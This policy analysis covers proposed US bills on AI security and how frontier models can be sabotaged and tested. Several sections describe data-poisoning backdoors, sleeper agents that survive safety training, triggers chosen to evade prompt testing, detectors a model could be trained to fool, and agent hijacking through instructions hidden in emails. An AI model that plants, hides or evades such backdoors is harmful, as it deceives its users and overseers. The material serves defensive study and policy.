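The U.S. Senate's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (S. 4615, 2026) would give the Center a more active role. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence approved the bill by 14 votes to 3 on May 20, 2026, according to its *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). These provisions are proposals, since the House would also have to agree to the committee's wording.

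Section 701 would require the NSA's director to set up a pilot programme within 180 days of enactment and run it for three years. Through the Center, the NSA could share intelligence and "threat information" with AI companies. That term includes adversaries' use of American AI for hacking, weapons design, influence campaigns or surveillance. It also includes signs that someone has compromised an AI system, and attempts to extract a model's abilities without permission, which would cover distillation by a foreign rival.

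The bill does not define sabotage separately, but its definition of threat information includes any activity by foreign entities of concern to "sabotage or otherwise clandestinely degrade artificial intelligence systems" or their supply chain, which includes training data, software libraries and computing environments. The word "degrade" is a poor fit for a backdoor, since a model with a backdoor may perform its ordinary tasks as well as before. But another part of the definition covers any compromise of a system's integrity, so the NSA could probably share a warning about a backdoor.

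The pilot's purpose is a greater difficulty, because it may not cover some kinds of sabotage. The NSA would share information relevant to the "exploitation of access" to American AI systems and infrastructure, and companies could use it only against foreign activity of that kind. That clearly includes a spy who logs in to a lab's network with a stolen password, but an intelligence service that plants false documents on public websites may not have had access to anything. The drafters presumably wanted to cover both, because they included training data in the definition. They could remove the doubt by adding sabotage to the purpose.

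### Which companies would qualify

To take part, a company would have to develop, deploy or operate AI models or critical infrastructure for them, and provide those services to an intelligence agency or the Defense Department. It would also have to be a "United States citizen", by which the drafters probably meant an American firm.

The committee's report describes the recipients as frontier AI developers, but the bill does not require a company to work at the frontier. A small firm that sold the Air Force a program for recognising aircraft in photographs would qualify. If the developer of the country's most capable model had no military or intelligence customers, it would not qualify, although foreign spies would have at least as much reason to attack it.

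A frontier lab could fail to qualify under section 701. Vincent (2026) reports in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* that in May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight technology companies for its classified networks, including OpenAI and Google. The Pentagon left out Anthropic after a dispute over how the military could use the company's models. Anthropic would qualify only if it still supplied some part of the Defense Department or an intelligence agency. The bill forbids the director to exclude a company because of its political or ideological views, but this protects only companies that already qualify.

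The director would set further criteria, which may include the maturity of a company's security and whether it has employees with clearances. These are sensible conditions for receiving secrets, but they favour the labs that are already best protected. A young company with weak defences and no cleared staff might receive none.

The committee has also tried to reach more developers, though only through report language. Its report directs the National Counterintelligence and Security Center, which is part of the DNI's office, and the FBI's counterintelligence division to draw up a joint strategy for briefing AI developers, infrastructure providers, and academic and nonprofit researchers, including those without a government contract. The committee says it has repeatedly heard of a gap in the government's contact with AI firms about counterintelligence risks, and it recommends faster clearances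 or one-time access to classified information for leading vendors and researchers.

### Why the pilot could not set standards

Section 701 of the bill would limit the pilot to passing on information. The NSA could not use it to set standards, requirements or best practices for developing or deploying AI, and a company's participation would not count as government approval of its products. The pilot would also not be a means of making commercial, competition or technology policy outside the intelligence agencies' remit.

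The drafters do not explain the limit, but there are good reasons for it. A company might refuse to discuss a break-in with an agency that could use what it learned to regulate the company. An intelligence agency would also be a poor regulator, because it could justify a rule with secret evidence that the companies and the public could not challenge. And Congress would not want the NSA to steer the market towards companies that already work with it.

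But the limit would divide the Center's work awkwardly. If the Center found that three labs had left the same kind of server exposed, it could warn each lab through the pilot, but it would have to put any general recommendation in the guidance it writes under section 6601.

### A test-bed and research on hostile AI systems

Section 704 would revive the test-bed from the 2024 draft. Private and academic researchers could use it at a subsidised price to study AI security, and could test companies' unreleased models if the companies agreed. Other federal agencies could use it if they paid the costs. The NSA could restrict what researchers published only as far as necessary to protect classified or proprietary information. The NSA would also have to share guidance from the tests with vendors, but it could not delay a release, and vendors could choose whether to follow the guidance.

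CAISI already tests American models, so Congress would need a reason to pay for testing at the NSA as well. The best reason is that the NSA can design tests around attacks it has seen foreign services carry out, which it may not be allowed to describe to a civilian agency. But the NSA also spies on foreign computer systems, and a vendor might fear that it would keep a weakness secret in order to use it. Section 710 of the same bill concerns how the government reviews such weaknesses.

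Section 704 also has drafting faults. It would direct the NSA to use computing resources provided under President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. It also amends section 6504 without accounting for the changes made by section 6601. As a result, the Center's list of functions would contain two paragraphs numbered 4, and the duty to write guidance against theft would refer to the rules for the test-bed. A court or agency could probably work out what Congress meant, but negotiators should correct the numbering before a vote.

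Section 708 concerns attacks on the intelligence agencies themselves. It would require the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for those agencies, to begin studying within 90 days what happens when an adversary's AI system interacts directly with theirs. For example, if an agency used an AI program to sort incoming documents, a hostile AI agent might send it hundreds of slightly different files until it found wording that made the program mark a dangerous one as harmless. IARPA would stage such encounters with frontier models in an isolated computing environment and look for defences.

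This research would not directly protect any lab, but it could show which attacks foreign models make practical. IARPA would have to brief Congress within 180 days of enactment. If it began the research on the last permitted day, it would have only about three months of results to report. The duty would also depend on funding from Congress.

### Reporting duties for the Pentagon's suppliers

Under the NSA pilot, information would flow mainly from the government to companies, which could choose whether to share any in return. Two other bills would require some companies to report.

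Senator Kirsten Gillibrand introduced the U.S. Senate's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (2026), S. 4656, on June 2. It would apply to any company that develops or provides a frontier model for the Defense Department under contract, and the defence secretary would designate which models count. The company would have 72 hours after discovering an incident to report:

- theft of model weights or unauthorised access to them, including credible evidence of an attempt;
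- a foreign adversary's attempt to obtain sensitive information, for example by planting an employee;
- a compromise of the software, hardware, cloud services or data behind a model, if it could affect what the department receives;
- poisoning or unauthorised alteration of training data, saved copies of a model, its instructions, its safety filters or the tests used to evaluate it.

It would have seven days to report a serious vulnerability, such as a backdoor, or previously undisclosed alarming behaviour by the model, including deception and unauthorised action. The bill would collect reports of foreign sabotage and training failures through the same channel, which is sensible because the two can look alike at first.

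The deadlines could cause confusion. A lab that finds a backdoor would have a week to report it. If it then learned that someone had planted the backdoor by poisoning the training data, it would have 72 hours to report the poisoning. Cautious lawyers would probably advise labs to report every backdoor within 72 hours.

Gillibrand's other proposal, with Senator Jim Banks, is the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act, S. 5601. According to Vincent, it would cover companies with AI deals worth $100 million or more with the department, subject to further conditions. The defence secretary would have 180 days to issue the reporting rules. Companies would have to describe their security practices, say who has access to their model weights and training, and report unauthorised access, theft or sabotage. They would also have to disclose any time a model had evaded its safeguards or acted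 without a prompt. They would certify at least every 90 days that the information was still accurate and complete.

This bill's deadlines are similar to those in S. 4656. Companies would have to report national security incidents, such as the theft of model weights, within 72 hours of discovery. They would have seven days to report vulnerabilities and worrying behaviour, from when they learned that the problem was material.

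The $100 million threshold would exclude small suppliers, but which larger companies it covered would depend on how the department measured it. In 2025 the Pentagon announced contracts with four frontier AI companies worth up to $200 million each. These companies would be covered if the department counted the maximum value of a contract, but perhaps not if it counted only the money spent. A foreign intelligence service could also attack a small supplier that provides training data to several large labs. The duty to report would then fall on the labs, which might be the last to learn of the attack.

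S. 4656 also strictly limits autonomous weapons and the domestic use of military AI, which could lose it votes. Vincent mentions no such limits in S. 5601, so the narrower bill may be more likely to pass. Fox's *Sen. Jim Banks warns of Chinese insider threats in US AI labs* describes a reporting requirement for government contractors as legislation that Banks worked on in the defence bill, which suggests that he hopes to pass it as part of that bill. Banks is particularly concerned about Chinese nationals working in American labs. A list of who can access the weights would help investigators whatever an employee's nationality, while a search limited to Chinese citizens would miss an American bribed by a foreign service.

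### How a warning would reach a lab

A hypothetical case shows where these rules would require action. Suppose NSA analysts intercept messages showing that a foreign intelligence service has altered a free software library that labs use to filter training data. The altered version lets through thousands of planted documents. An American lab has used it to filter the training data for a model that the Pentagon has bought, and the model now writes insecure code for one type of military radio.

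| Step | Under section 6601 | If Congress passed the bills |
|---|---|---|
| The NSA warns the lab | Not required | Permitted under the pilot, if the lab takes part |
| The NSA prepares a version without secret details | Not required | The NSA must have procedures for doing this |
| The lab checks its model | Not required | Not required by the pilot |
| The lab reports the tampering to the Pentagon | Not required, though its contracts may require it | Required within 72 hours of discovery for covered contractors |
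| The Pentagon sends the report to the AI Security Center | Not required | Required under S. 4656, with no time limit |
| The Pentagon tells the armed services committees | Not required | Required under S. 4656 within seven days |
| The Center warns other labs that used the library | Not required | Permitted under the pilot, for labs that take part |

The first step is the most doubtful. Even under the pilot, the director "may" authorise sharing but would never have to. He might have a strong reason to hold back, since the foreign service would notice if the lab suddenly stopped using the library and might guess that the NSA was reading its messages. Meanwhile, the Pentagon would keep using the model. Other rules, including classified ones, might require a warning in some cases, but the pilot would set no deadline for the decision.

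If the warning did arrive, the lab would have trouble acting on it fully. Without the NSA's permission, it could share the intelligence only with American intelligence agencies and other companies that qualify for the pilot. The volunteers who maintain the library could repair it for everyone, but the lab could not tell them why they should. It would also need permission to tell CAISI or the UK AI Security Institute, since neither is an American intelligence agency. The NSA could solve much of this by preparing a short unclassified version for wider release. The bill mentions such methods but does not require the agency to use them in any particular case.

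If the lab discovered the planted documents itself, S. 4656 would require it to report them and the Pentagon to pass the report to the Center. The bill does not provide for warnings to the rest of the industry, so neither the lab nor the Pentagon would have to alert the other labs that used the same library.

### Voluntary or compulsory duties

Supporters of voluntary sharing can point out that companies speak more freely when a report cannot be used against them. Section 701 would exempt shared information from public disclosure and protect companies' trade secrets. Companies may also hesitate to share warnings with one another, because competition law restricts cooperation between rivals. Capitol Releases quotes the Software & Information Industry Association supporting a bill from Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks that would give AI companies antitrust protection for sharing threat information.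 The industry's support is some evidence that companies would use a voluntary channel, though they also have an interest in preferring it to a compulsory one.

S. 4656 requires only an initial report of what the company knows within three days of discovering an incident, with updates later. This addresses another objection to compulsory reports, that they might be hasty because three days is a short time to establish whether someone poisoned a dataset of billions of documents.

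The risk of collecting so much information in one place is harder to address. Under S. 5601, the Pentagon would hold descriptions of each large supplier's security and of who has access to its weights. A foreign service that stole those files would know which employees to recruit at several labs. S. 4656 would require procedures to protect reports, but it lets the secretary design those procedures. The department could reduce the risk by letting companies keep the employees' names and inspecting those records on site when necessary.

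The case for compulsory reporting is that a lab has good reasons to hide sabotage. A lab that reported it could lose customers, contracts and investors, while much of the benefit would go to rivals that used the same data or software. The Pentagon would also bear part of the harm if a model it relies on were corrupted. Banks argues that the department needs enough visibility to stop insider threats. Gillibrand warns that it is deploying very powerful AI without sensible guardrails. Both arguments are strongest for confirmed tampering with a model the government already uses, where the government has a clear right to know as the buyer.

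The arguments for mandatory reporting are weaker for vague suspicions, which companies might report in large numbers to protect themselves legally. A duty that applies only to contractors also has limited reach, since a lab can avoid it by turning down Pentagon contracts. Congress could require contractors to report confirmed theft or tampering and let every lab share suspicions voluntarily. It would also need to give the NSA a duty, such as deciding by a fixed deadline whether to warn an affected lab and recording its reasons if it decides not to.

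## How a frontier model can be sabotaged and what testing can detect

A lab can report sabotage only after noticing it. Some attacks, like a fire that stops a data centre during a training run, are obvious at once, but others, like a backdoor, could stay hidden for years. Testers usually look for hidden sabotage by prompting the finished model, and they can easily miss it.

### Where a state could interfere

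A state could interfere at any stage of a model's development or release. The developer first collects text, code and other material, much of it from public websites. Its engineers write training code that relies on free software libraries, which outsiders often maintain. They run this code for weeks or months on thousands of chips and regularly save copies of the weights. After further training to make the model helpful and safe, the developer copies the weights to the computers that serve its customers, or publishes them.

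| Point of attack | Possible harm | Visibility | Proposed defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | A backdoor, or bad advice on a chosen subject | Low, because the planted documents are a tiny share of the total | Filter the data, record its sources and search the model for backdoors |
| Software libraries | Malware on the lab's computers, or silent changes to the data or the training | Moderate: scanners find known malware, but a small change looks like a bug | Scan each new version and compare it with a reviewed copy |
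| Training code | Failed experiments, or a model that learns less than it should | Low if each change is small | Have a second engineer approve changes, and log who made them |
| Weights | A backdoor or worse performance in the copy that customers use | Low in ordinary use, high if the lab compares the file with the original | Limit who can alter the file, and check it before use |
| Staff | Any of the above | Depends on how closely the lab logs its employees' actions | Background checks and narrow access rights |
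| Chips | Wrong calculations or early failures | High for failures, low for rare errors | Repeat some calculations on chips from another supplier |
| Data centres and power supply | Months of lost training | Immediate, although the cause may be unclear | Physical security, spare parts and suppliers outside rival states |

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) distinguishes tampering with code from tampering with weights. An attacker can hide malicious code in a library, or in a model file so that loading the model runs the code. Security staff already have scanners that look for such code, but these scanners do not detect a backdoor in the weights, because the weights contain no malicious program.

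Whether engineers notice sabotage also depends on what they expect. Training runs fail for many innocent reasons, so a team that gets poor results will usually look for its own mistakes first. A saboteur who only wanted to slow a rival's research could make small changes for months before anyone suspected an attack.

### How much poisoned data an attacker needs

Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of the training data, such as 0.1%, which would make large models hard to poison. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens (words or parts of words), 0.1% is about 155,000 documents of the length used in the main experiment on this question.

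*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports that 250 poisoned documents were enough in that experiment. The researchers, mainly from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (individual weights). They trained each size on about 20 tokens of data per parameter, a standard ratio, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the data and repeated every combination three times, for 72 models in all.

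Each poisoned document contained the opening of an ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish. To test for a backdoor, the researchers gave each model 300 prompts with and without the trigger and measured perplexity, which is high when text is unpredictable. They counted a rise of more than 50 as a successful attack. With 250 or 500 poisoned documents, perplexity rose by more than 200 at every model size, but with 100 documents the attack failed. For the largest model, 250 documents were 0.00016% of the training data.

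The researchers suggest that larger models learn from fewer examples, which offsets the larger amount of clean data. They found a similar pattern when they resumed training an existing 6.9-billion-parameter model and taught it to switch from English to German. They also poisoned the later stage of training, in which developers teach a model to refuse harmful requests. The trigger then made Meta's Llama 3.1 8B comply with requests it would otherwise refuse, and raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

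However, a government cannot infer from the figure of 250 how many documents an attacker would need to sabotage a frontier model. Frontier models are much larger than 13 billion parameters, and a backdoor that produces gibberish is simpler than one that inserts a usable flaw into software. The documents would also have to get past the lab's filters. The language-switching backdoor gradually weakened with continued training on clean data.

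They also did not test whether their backdoors would survive safety training, though earlier work gives some reason to think they could. In 2024, Anthropic researchers built models with backdoors, known as "sleeper agents", and Microsoft reports that several kinds of safety training failed to remove the hidden behaviour. According to Souly and colleagues, these backdoors were more likely to persist in larger models, but the Anthropic team had not planted them during pretraining, the first and longest stage of training. Another group did so and found that some backdoors survived, in models of up to 7 billion parameters.

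In more encouraging later work, *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes a training method that removed backdoors more effectively, even when the defenders did not know the trigger. Experiments have demonstrated most of the steps of an attack, but Souly and colleagues say they did not demonstrate the whole sequence, from planted documents to a backdoor in a finished product.

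### The limit of testing with prompts

A tester without access to a model's weights can only send prompts and read the answers, which is called black-box testing. If a trigger appears in a share *p* of the test prompts, the probability that *n* independent prompts all miss it is (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the chance of finding it at least once is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. A 95% chance requires *n* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*) prompts, which is close to 3/*p* when *p* is small.

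| Share of prompts with the trigger | Chance that 10,000 prompts find it | Prompts needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | Almost 100% | About 300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | Almost 100% | About 3,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | About 10% | About 300,000 |
| 1 in 10 million | About 0.1% | About 30 million |

Some real triggers are common enough for random prompts to set them off. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) measured how often backdoors based on ordinary words fired on 5,000 general-purpose prompts. One-word triggers fired on about 1% of them, and combinations of four or five words on about 0.1%, so a few thousand random prompts would probably set off either kind.

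But the attacker can choose a trigger that ordinary prompts never contain. Then *p* is zero, and no number of these prompts will find it. Guessing at random is not much better. There are about 209 billion possible eight-letter strings, so a tester who tried one random string per prompt would need more than 600 billion prompts for a 95% chance of finding a particular one.

The trigger may also be rare in tests but common where the attacker wants it to fire. For example, the name of a radar used by one navy might appear in no public test set but in half the prompts that the navy's engineers write. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites earlier work in which the trigger was a set of short strings spread across a conversation, or fine-tuning (further training for a particular purpose). If fine-tuning is the trigger, a tester could send unlimited prompts to the original model without seeing the harmful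 behaviour.

Imprecise backdoors are somewhat easier for testers to find. Microsoft found that part of a trigger was often enough to activate a backdoor, and that in some models a single token was enough. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that entirely different words could also set off harmful responses. This makes *p* larger than the attacker intended. However, phrases similar to the trigger mostly failed to activate the backdoors that Souly and colleagues planted, so testers cannot count on a backdoor being imprecise.

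The formula also assumes that testers recognise the harmful behaviour. Gibberish is easy to recognise, but a deliberate security flaw in a program is hard to tell from the mistakes that every coding model sometimes makes. If testers recognised the behaviour only one time in ten, they would need ten times as many prompts. A clean result from 300,000 prompts therefore makes it unlikely that a recognisable backdoor is triggered by more than about 1 in 100,000 prompts of the same kind, but it provides little evidence about other kinds of prompts.

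### What access to the weights adds

A tester who has the model's weights can look for signs of a backdoor inside the model instead of relying on finding the trigger by chance. Microsoft's scanner first prompts the model with special markers from the model's chat format, which can make a backdoored model repeat fragments of the data used to poison it. It then picks out suspicious strings from these fragments and ranks them by their effect on the model. A real trigger tends to hold the model's attention almost regardless of the rest of the prompt, and it sharply narrows the range of likely answers.

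*Compositional Threat Analysis* reports that the scanner detected 36 of 41 models with backdoors that produced a fixed response, and wrongly flagged none of 13 clean models. Thirteen models are too few to rule out frequent false alarms, since a scanner that wrongly flagged 20% of clean models would still pass all 13 about one time in 18. In another test, the backdoor made six models write insecure code in varying ways, which is closer to what a saboteur might want. The scanner recovered a working trigger in most of the six, but not all.

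The first step can also fail if the model rarely repeats its poisoned data. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested this with a backdoor triggered by obsessive talk about Harry Potter. The model wrote 512 passages without a prompt, and only one was related to the backdoor. That passage stood out in a comparison of the model's internal activity with that of a second model. Testers could use such comparisons to decide which outputs to examine.

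Another method compares a model's weights before and after fine-tuning. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) reports that this method wrongly flagged 2 of 6 clean models that had been trained at a different speed from the clean models used to set its alarm threshold. After a correction, it flagged none of them and still caught every backdoored model in a run of 50 suspects. A government assessing a foreign lab would face the same difficulty, because it would rarely know how the lab had trained its model and might mistake an unusual training method for sabotage.

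Other tools examine each input while the model is running. *Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering* (2026) tested one on models that process images and text. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) tested another on models that fill in masked text instead of writing one word after another. These tools' false-alarm rates cannot be compared with a model scanner's, because they count wrongly flagged inputs rather than wrongly flagged models.

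| Test | Unit | Backdoors found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's scanner, fixed responses | Model | 36 of 41 | 0 of 13 |
| *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, after correction | Model | All, in a run of 50 suspects | 0 of 6 |
| *Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering*, image retrieval | Input | 1,386 of 1,500 | 9.93% |
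| The same tool, refusing requests | Input | 500 of 500 | 2.6% |
| *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models*, clean models | Prompt | Not applicable | 5.2% to 7.6% |

Even at a rate of 2.6%, a department that sent 100,000 harmless prompts a day would get 2,600 false alarms, and its staff would soon start to ignore them.

*SpecGuard* (2026) uses a signal that takes less computation to obtain. Many AI services save time by having a small "draft" model predict the next words, which the main model then accepts or rejects. The draft model predicts backdoored answers poorly, so the main model rejects more of its predictions. Short, harmless answers can cause false alarms because they too can have low acceptance rates. The method may also miss an attack if the draft model has learned the same backdoor, so a customer should not get both models from a supplier it distrusts.

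If testers already know the trigger, they can study how it works. In *LLM Forensics* (2026), researchers at Inria, the French computer science institute, examined models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters that switched to French or German after a trigger. They found internal patterns that almost perfectly separated triggered prompts from others. Suppressing some of these patterns stopped the switch, but others only indicated that the trigger was present, so removing them would leave the backdoor working.

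Testers may also be able to detect misbehaviour without finding the trigger. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cites work on sleeper agents in which a simple detector used a model's internal activity to predict when the model would misbehave. The detector ranked a misbehaving case above a normal one more than 99% of the time. But the researchers had built those models themselves, and an attacker who knew about such detectors might train a model to evade them.

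Training records give a different kind of evidence. With the full dataset, investigators can search for phrases that repeatedly precede strange text and trace the documents to their source. Logs of changes to the code and weights can show who made an alteration and when, which helps distinguish sabotage from an unintended result of training. But Souly and colleagues cite an attack in which the model learned to respond to a secret prompt that never appeared in its training data, so a search for the prompt would have found nothing.

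An American agency has much better prospects of finding sabotage at a cooperative American lab than of finding a backdoor in a Chinese product, because the lab can share its weights and records. A Chinese open-weight model usually comes without its full training data, and a model offered only through an online service comes without its weights as well. The published backdoor scanners are also unproven on the largest models. Microsoft tested its scanner on models of up to 14 billion parameters, while DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion.

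### DeepSeek-R1 and politically sensitive prompts

The best-known claim that a Chinese model writes worse code for some users than for others concerns DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025. *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), from the American cybersecurity company CrowdStrike, describes the test behind this claim. CrowdStrike ran the published weights itself so that filters in DeepSeek's app could not affect the results. It wrote 50 coding tasks and combined each with 121 descriptions of the customer, such as a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan. It sent every prompt five times, for a total of 30,250 requests, and had another language model judge the security of the code.

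Without any such description, 19% of the programs were vulnerable. When the programs were for an industrial control system in Tibet, 27.2% had severe vulnerabilities. CrowdStrike describes this as an increase of almost 50%, which is true in relative terms, but the absolute difference is about eight percentage points. Each description was tested on 250 programs, so the Tibet result means about 20 more vulnerable programs than the baseline would predict. CrowdStrike also reports significantly less secure code after mentions of Uyghurs and of Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China. DeepSeek-R1 refused 45% of requests to write code for Falun Gong, sometimes after drafting a detailed plan.

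Lawfare suspects that CrowdStrike selected its worst results, because the company gives an exact rate for one narrow scenario but not for Taiwan, Hong Kong or Tibet in general. The judge is another weakness because political words in the code might have affected its judgments, although it agreed with a human expert on a reasonable 91% of 85 sampled answers. A full table of results and a check by human reviewers who could not see the political references would address both concerns.

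It is unclear whether anyone has replicated the coding result. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) independently tested the same model, DeepSeek-R1, but on 100 questions about China-sensitive topics. The model's answers differed markedly from those of the comparison models, most of which were Western, but its answers on sensitive American topics did not. This supports the idea that politics affects the model's behaviour, but it does not show that the code it writes is less secure. A version hosted by Amazon's cloud service showed no such difference on the Chinese topics, so an agency should test the version its staff will use.

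CrowdStrike does not claim to have found deliberate sabotage, and thinks DeepSeek probably did not train the model to write insecure code. It suggests that training the model to follow Chinese political rules may have taught it to associate certain groups with bad things, and that this association affected unrelated tasks. The harm to a Tibetan customer would be the same whether or not DeepSeek intended it, but a government would need evidence of intent before accusing DeepSeek of planting a backdoor.

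CrowdStrike's black-box testing found the effect because the company could guess which subjects might matter and compared rates across thousands of programs. A trigger unrelated to any well-known political dispute would have been much harder to guess.

### What has happened to real labs

The clearest public allegation of sabotage at an AI developer comes from ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. According to TechNode's *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering* (2024), the company accused a doctoral intern of tampering with a model training project in June and July 2024 because he was unhappy with how it allocated resources. ByteDance dismissed him that August and later sued him for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million). The Star's *ByteDance seeks US$1.1mil damages from intern in AI breach case, report says* (2024) notes that such a large claim against an intern is unusual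 in China.

The scale of the damage is disputed. Rogelberg (2024) put it at $10 million in the headline of *The company that owns TikTok just fired an intern who ‘maliciously interfered’*. TechNode's *Doctoral intern dismissed for disrupting ByteDance AI training* (2024) reports that ByteDance called online claims of multimillion-dollar losses and 8,000 affected chips exaggerated, and said its commercial projects were unharmed. ByteDance had an interest in playing down the damage to its products, but also in showing a court that the damage was serious.

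ChinaTalk's *ByteDance gets Suxtnet'd, Taiwan Healthcare and Internet Democracy* translates a more detailed account from people who said they were the intern's colleagues. They alleged that he altered a software library, stopped experiments at random and changed the weights of other people's models. They also alleged that he attended the meetings where colleagues tried to find the fault, and used what he heard to adjust his attacks. If these unverified claims are accurate, one insider interfered at several of the points in the first table, causing nearly 30 people to lose months of work. None of these reports gives evidence that a state was involved.

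The proven case at an American lab involved theft. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage*, a jury convicted Linwei Ding of stealing thousands of pages of AI trade secrets for China's benefit. The case shows that an insider could get sensitive material out of a leading company, but stealing documents is different from altering a model unnoticed.

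Anthropic has accused Chinese companies of copying its models' abilities through distillation. According to *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, the company attributes more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to operators linked to Alibaba. Anthropic could lose its lead as a result, but distillation does not damage Claude, and the companies would have no reason to corrupt a model whose answers they were using to train their own.

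Gladstone AI, a firm that advises the American government, has reported one attempt at physical sabotage. TIME's *Exclusive Report* says that the firm's researchers heard from officials and data centre operators about an attack on a particular component of a large American AI data centre. The attack would have shut the facility for months if it had succeeded. The researchers did not name the company, the component or the attacker, so outsiders cannot check the account.

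None of these cases is a proven attempt by a state to corrupt a frontier model. That is only weak evidence that no state has tried, because labs can often keep incidents secret. Colville points out in *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity* that China requires companies to report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities but not to the public, and that the United States has no comprehensive federal rule guaranteeing public disclosure. The lab itself might also not know about a well-made backdoor.

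### What is only feared

Gladstone's larger warnings are predictions. TIME reports Gladstone's claim that a $20,000 attack could disable a $2 billion data centre for six months to a year. The firm removed the details of the attack from the public version of its report, so other engineers cannot judge whether it would work. Gladstone also expects China to delay replacement parts in a crisis. Chinese factories make most or all of the supply of many critical parts, and this dependence is a good reason to hold spares, whatever the chance of an attack.

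Fears about chips also rest on what an attacker would have the opportunity to do. Someone with access to a chip's design or manufacture could in principle make it fail early or calculate wrongly. Failures would be costly but visible. Planting a backdoor this way seems much harder than planting documents on the web, because the attacker would have to predict how small errors in billions of calculations would change what a model learned.

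Claims about spies are also hard to assess. NDTV's *China Already Has Spies At Anthropic And OpenAI* quotes Jacob Coxon, a former researcher at both companies, as "90% sure" that Chinese spies work there. He offered no evidence in the published accounts. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, called the statement irresponsible, according to Antena 3's Romanian report *„China deja are spioni” în laboratoarele de AI ale SUA*. Coxon was warning mainly about theft. Even if he is right, a spy who wanted to keep stealing research would have a reason not to damage the models, because an investigation could expose the spy.

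## How governments test models from foreign labs

Between September 2025 and July 2026, CAISI published evaluations of models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai. It measured how capable the models were and, in some cases, how easily attackers could misuse them and how closely their answers followed Chinese government positions. CAISI is also supposed to look for backdoors, but it did not report searching for them in any of its four evaluations since December 2025. Tests that rely on prompts would probably miss a backdoor with a well-chosen trigger.

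In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the Biden-era AI Safety Institute into CAISI, which is part of the department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept. Ditches ‘Safety’ in AISI Rebrand* lists its initial duties, which included assessing adversaries' AI systems and the adoption of foreign AI. A month later, President Trump's AI Action Plan directed CAISI to research frontier models from China and publish its evaluations, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. The instruction to publish was new. Both sets of instructions came from the executive branch, so the administration could end the work without asking Congress.

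By October 2026 the centre had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. Its evaluations of Chinese models carry the older name.

### From download to publication

CAISI can test a Chinese open-weight model without the developer's help. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI downloaded the weights from Hugging Face, a public website for sharing models, and ran them on cloud servers it controlled. It did not use Z.ai's or DeepSeek's online services, so neither company could see the test questions or give CAISI a better-behaved version than its customers get. CAISI acknowledges that a developer's own service may produce different results, especially in tests of security and safeguards.

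The testers then check that they are running the model properly. They use the settings its developer recommends and try to reproduce some of the developer's published scores. If they got a much lower score on the same science questions, they would first suspect a fault in their own set-up.

UK AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested Kimi K3, Moonshot AI's latest model, before its weights were published. Moonshot released the model on July 16, 2026 and planned to publish the weights by July 27. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared on July 23. The two bodies ran only a selection of cyber tests because of how the model was hosted, and they did not identify the host. They had no power to delay publication of the weights, but they could warn defenders before anyone was able to download them.

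None of these evaluations mentions special access granted by a Chinese developer. American developers appear to have been more helpful, since CAISI measured the capabilities of some of their models without safeguards that are always on in the public versions.

CAISI then chooses American models for comparison. It uses leading models such as OpenAI's GPT-5.5 to compare capability, and looks for a cheap model of similar ability to compare costs. In its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI (2026) excluded American models that performed significantly worse on public benchmarks or cost significantly more per token, which left only GPT-5.4 mini.

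The capability tests cover subjects such as mathematics, science, software engineering and hacking. Some consist of short-answer questions, while others have the model work as an agent within a fixed budget of "weighted" tokens. CAISI counts each token the model writes as one and each new input token as 0.23, then adds 0.02 for every input token, whether new or reread. For example, an agent that wrote 300,000 tokens and processed 10 million input tokens, 400,000 of them new, would use 592,000 weighted tokens. That would exceed the budget of 500,000 for SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real software faults to repair, but not the budget of one million for the hacking challenges.

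In its security tests, CAISI puts the model in a simulated office with emails, a calendar and documents, and hides an attacker's instructions among them. This type of attack is called agent hijacking. For instance, a user might ask for a summary of the day's messages, and one of them tells the agent to send the user's password to a stranger. CAISI tries 31 publicly known attacks on each model and measures how well the most effective ones work in new scenarios. It also uses an automated system to search for attacks tailored to the model.

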